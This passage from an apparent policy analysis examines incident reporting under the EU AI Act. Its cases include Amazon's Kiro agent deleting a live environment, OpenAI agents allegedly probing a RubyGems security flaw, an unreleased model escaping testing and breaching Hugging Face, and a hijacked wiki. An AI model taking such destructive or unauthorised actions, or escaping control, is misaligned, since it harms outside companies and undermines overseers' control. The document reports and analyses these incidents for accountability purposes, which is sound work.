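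*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It sorts a company's options by whether its activities fall within the Act's scope, whether an exemption applies, and which category the Act places them in. The claims about research and the market concern scope and exemptions. Such claims can be sound, but they deserve scrutiny because the company controls many of the facts behind them, such as when it releases a model.

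### The Amazon outage

In December 2025, a service that lets customers of Amazon's cloud business track their spending was down for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual work.

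The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested, since both accept that Kiro was involved and that the access controls were too loose. Deleting the environment required both the permission and the agent's use of it. "User error" is therefore well supported as one cause, but Amazon needed more evidence to call it the only one.

A person with the same access could also have deleted the environment, so Amazon's argument about other tools can be tested by comparing how often Kiro would do so with how often a competent engineer, or another coding agent, would when given the same task. If engineers would delete it once in 100 attempts and Kiro 30 times, the agent's choice mattered a great deal. If the rates were similar, Amazon would be right that AI's involvement was a coincidence.

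Amazon afterwards required a second person to review access to live systems. That fits Amazon's explanation, but it is weak evidence about the agent's role, because the check would be sensible whichever explanation was right. Both accounts also call for some caution, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

Kiro is a composite product that can run on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Even if the agent's decision was a cause, the fault could lie in the general-purpose model, in Kiro's scaffold or in the engineer's request. The public dispute over whether the cause was "AI" or "user" also did not distinguish between these possibilities, and the distinction matters for a model provider.

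### OpenAI's record in 2026

OpenAI's three best-known incidents of 2026 raise the questions of whether an incident was serious and whether the model was on the market. The company reported two of them to the AI Office, and no formal report on the third was known by mid-September.

| Incident | Report to the AI Office | Main argument that no report was due | Main argument that one was |
|---|---|---|---|
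| German wiki, May | Filed; date and legal basis undisclosed | No listed harm is known | The full effects may not have been clear |
| RubyGems, May | No formal report by 18 September | OpenAI could not confirm the most serious allegation | Outside researchers alleged an attempt to exploit a security flaw |
| Hugging Face, July | Disclosed | The model chiefly responsible was unreleased and in testing | A released model also took part, and the breach affected a real company |

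Sources conflict on whether the wiki was reported. A Euractiv article on 18 September listed it as unreported, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed on 7 September that a report had arrived, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Regnier's direct confirmation is the better evidence.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent the report. The date matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay. OpenAI publicly confirmed the event on 5 September, and Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks. A delay of that length would need explaining only if the Act required a report.

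The argument that no report was due seems stronger. The Next Web points out that nothing was stolen and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, adds that the Code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event. Anyone arguing for a duty to report would have to identify a harm on the Act's list, such as serious damage to the site owner's property, or a reasonable suspicion of one. The loss of control is worrying but is not itself on that list. Hennis suggests that OpenAI may have filed anyway because it had just said its disclosure practices needed to expand.

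OpenAI said that its agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information on RubyGems, a public software registry. It could not confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had also looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. That is weaker than a denial, and comparing the registry's server logs with OpenAI's traces should show which account is right. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attempt would probably be a near miss, which providers have to track but not report.

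Euractiv infers from the missing report that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The wiki filing is evidence against this, since a company that consistently read the term narrowly would probably not have reported that event. Three cases are too few to show a policy.

### Whether testing before release is exempt

The Hugging Face breach clearly harmed an outside company, so the dispute is about the model's status. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* sets out the argument that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market, and the duty to report applies to providers of models on the market. OpenAI says that an internal research model it never released was chiefly responsible. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines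 for providers of general-purpose AI models*, supports the same reading because it leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees. He considers it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

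The simplest of the three main replies is that a released model took part. DW reports that OpenAI said the incident involved its recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, argues that OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving Sol because the model was available in Europe. The exemption would not apply, because testing a model that is already on sale is not testing before release. This argument holds only if Sol was on the European market when the test ran and contributed to the breach, and an investigator would have to check both.

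Another reply is that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex notes. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. That definition fits a planned trial much better than an escape from a closed test.

The Commission's own argument is based on a model's effects in the EU. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act while a model is being tested, but could if the model escaped and affected the EU market. The breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission also told MLex that it would assess each incident separately, and that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Recital 97 gives some support to this, because it exempts models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to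 a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

The Act's wording supports the exemption for an unreleased model considered alone, because placing a model on the market means supplying it, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy, since the most capable models are in testing before anyone can buy them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that it would need updating if the exemption were that broad, and that case-by-case assessment does not give companies enough legal certainty.

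If the Act covers the breach because a released model took part in it, it is less clear that the Act would cover an escape involving only unreleased models. That fits Bastians and Herbosch's warning that future incidents may not be reportable. No court has decided the question. A provider in OpenAI's position can report the event and state in the report that it does not accept that it was required to do so.

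The exemption rarely matters for composite products, because customers are already using the model. It could matter if a software supplier gave some shoppers an unreleased model as an experiment. Those shoppers would be using the model in the course of ordinary business, even if the supplier called it testing.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office does not have to accept a denial as written. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers designed to escalate, starting with requests for information.

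Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a model provider for its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If a provider denies that its model caused the harm, the AI Office could ask for the raw output, the version record, the reruns and the internal note explaining why the company did not report.

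The first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". More than 30 companies received requests, according to MLex. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, which contains the reporting duty. Bot Mutiny reports that the AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Uuk writes that it asked for more details in November, including about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

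If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The experts could then repeat a provider's reruns using a comparison they choose themselves.

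Both articles are addressed to the model provider. They do not let the AI Office demand the retailer's product sheet or the guard model's log, so the Office can face the same gaps in the evidence as the provider. The Office's complaint tool, whistleblower tool and channel for downstream providers may fill some of these gaps, but only if someone chooses to come forward.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million. For one with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

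A provider can be fined for failing to report, and separately for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A misleading denial in such a reply can be punishable even if the provider had no duty to report. The rule on replies would not cover the same denial in a press release. If a lawyer sends the reply, the provider remains responsible for it.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases, and Article 101 allows a fine if the provider doesn't comply. Scannell therefore seems too pessimistic in telling MLex that the Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Scannell's doubt about how much restricting a model would achieve if it remains available online is more convincing.

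The EU's lack of capacity to check providers' claims may be the larger problem. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. A provider's denial that its model caused harm is a clear example, because the AI Office has to learn of an incident before it can question the provider's explanation.

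### Rules that make a denial harder

The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies one less reason to deny that their model caused harm. They still have reason to deny it, because a court deciding on compensation can consider the facts in a report. Laws on cars, medical devices and defective products go further by changing what a company has to show.

In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered carmakers to report certain crashes if a driver-assistance system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The duty to report did not depend on whether the system had caused the crash, so a carmaker could not avoid reporting by blaming the driver.

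The 30-second window also covers a system that switches off just before impact. In 2022 the regulator examined 16 crashes in which Tesla cars had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, and found that Autopilot had given up control, on average, less than one second before impact. If the rule had covered only systems in use at the moment of impact, the company could truthfully have said in many of these cases that Autopilot was off.

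A use-based rule would suit some AI agents, since an agent that deletes a database is in use when the damage happens. It works less well for advice. In the cleaning-products case, the injury happened two days after the answer, so a 30-second window would miss it. A window of several days would catch far too many unrelated harms. If 100 million people use a chatbot every day and one in ten people goes into hospital each year, about 27,000 of those users would enter hospital on an average day by coincidence. A workable rule for chatbots would have to require that the model had advised the person on the activity that led to the harm.

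US rules require a medical-device manufacturer to report when it has information that reasonably suggests its device "may have caused or contributed" to a death or serious injury. The definition of that phrase expressly includes events that result from user error, poor design or inadequate labelling, so a manufacturer can't refuse to report just because a nurse used the device incorrectly.

The manufacturer can decide not to report an incident if the information would lead someone qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a doctor, to conclude that the device played no part. It must then keep a record of its reasoning that inspectors can read. The Code of Practice would benefit from the same rule, because an unexplained decision not to report is the hardest kind of denial to check. Under EU medical device law, a manufacturer that is uncertain whether an incident is reportable must report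 it.

A low threshold does not guarantee accurate reports. Lalani and colleagues (2021, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) studied US device reports and estimated that about 23% of those in which the patient had died were filed under another category, such as injury or malfunction. This matters because the regulator pays closer attention to reports filed as deaths. Some of these choices may have been honest, since a reporter who thinks the device did not cause the death may file the event as a malfunction, but anyone searching for reports filed as deaths will then miss it. An AI incident report should therefore record the harm separately from the provider's opinion about what caused it.

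**Evidence and presumptions in compensation claims.** The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it can make the maker of a defective component liable to the injured person. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the Directive helps them in several ways:

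- If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.
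- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. It cannot reduce what it owes the injured person by showing that a third party also contributed, for example by supplying an incorrect product sheet. A component maker has a defence if the defect was due to the larger product's design or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. A model provider might use this defence if a two-sentence limit had left no room for a warning.

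These rules would not help the customer in the cleaning-products case, because the model and the assistant were on the market before December 2026. If both had been released in January 2027, the customer could ask the court to order disclosure of the raw output and the version record, using a screenshot and a hospital letter as evidence. If the model provider held these records and refused to disclose them, the court would presume that the model was defective. The provider could still argue that cleaning advice is information and that the Directive does not treat information as a product. The customer would reply that the defect was in the software that generated the advice. Courts have not yet decided this question.

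The Directive governs compensation and does not change the duty to report. It gives providers a reason to keep evidence that would test a claim that their model was not the cause, since they may need it to rebut a presumption. But some may avoid running tests whose results a court could later order them to disclose. The AI Office can counter this by asking providers for the tests.

### A checklist for a well-founded denial

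Suppose the model provider in the cleaning-products case wants to tell the AI Office that the false product sheet, not its model, caused the injury.

| Check | What the provider needs | Cleaning-products case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The kind of denial and the legal standard | Another component failed; Measure 9.3 of the Code |
| Model | A request log that identifies the version, and its release date | The provider's own model, released on 12 March 2026 |
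| Output | Raw output without the harmful content, or proof that it reached nobody | The model told the customer to mix the products, and she saw the answer unchanged |
| Other cause | Evidence that it acted instead of the model, not together with it | The sheet acted through the model's answer; with a correct sheet, 9 of 100 answers were still harmful |
| Comparison | A safer version, chosen in advance, that does no better | 5 harmful answers in 100, compared with 62 |
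| User | Evidence that the person did not rely on the output, or used the product in a way nobody could expect | She asked an ordinary question and followed the answer |
| Harm | Records showing that the harm falls below the legal threshold | Four days in hospital |
| Missing evidence | A list of records that are lost or withheld | No record of her plans before she asked |
| Review | A reader outside the team that built the model, and a statement of what would change the conclusion | Not yet done |

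One piece of evidence could be enough to support a denial, such as raw output without the harmful content or proof that another company's model answered. But every denial should identify the claim, the model and the missing evidence, and someone independent should review it. If the provider relies on having failed to reproduce the harmful answer, it should also say how many times it tried, because no harmful answers in 20 reruns is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

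This denial fails because, although the sheet contributed to the injury, the provider has no evidence that its model did not, and its own reruns suggest that the model did. The provider can truthfully say that the retailer's error was a major cause, but that error is not a reason not to report.

The result could be different in the version of the case where the model wrote a warning as its third sentence and the scaffold cut it off. The provider could then write:

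> We do not consider our model a cause of this injury. Its raw output included a warning never to use the two products on the same day. The supplier's session log shows that the scaffold removed this warning before the answer reached the customer's screen. The system prompt set a limit of two sentences, and our model wrote three. We have kept the output, the prompt, the session log and the model version for inspection.

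The sentence about the system prompt is awkward for the provider, because the supplier can argue that a model that obeyed the limit would have put the warning first. Omitting that sentence would make the denial look stronger, but only until the AI Office obtained the prompt. Measure 9.3, read literally, may cover a model that was merely involved, so the provider would be safer sending this explanation to the Office than keeping it on file.
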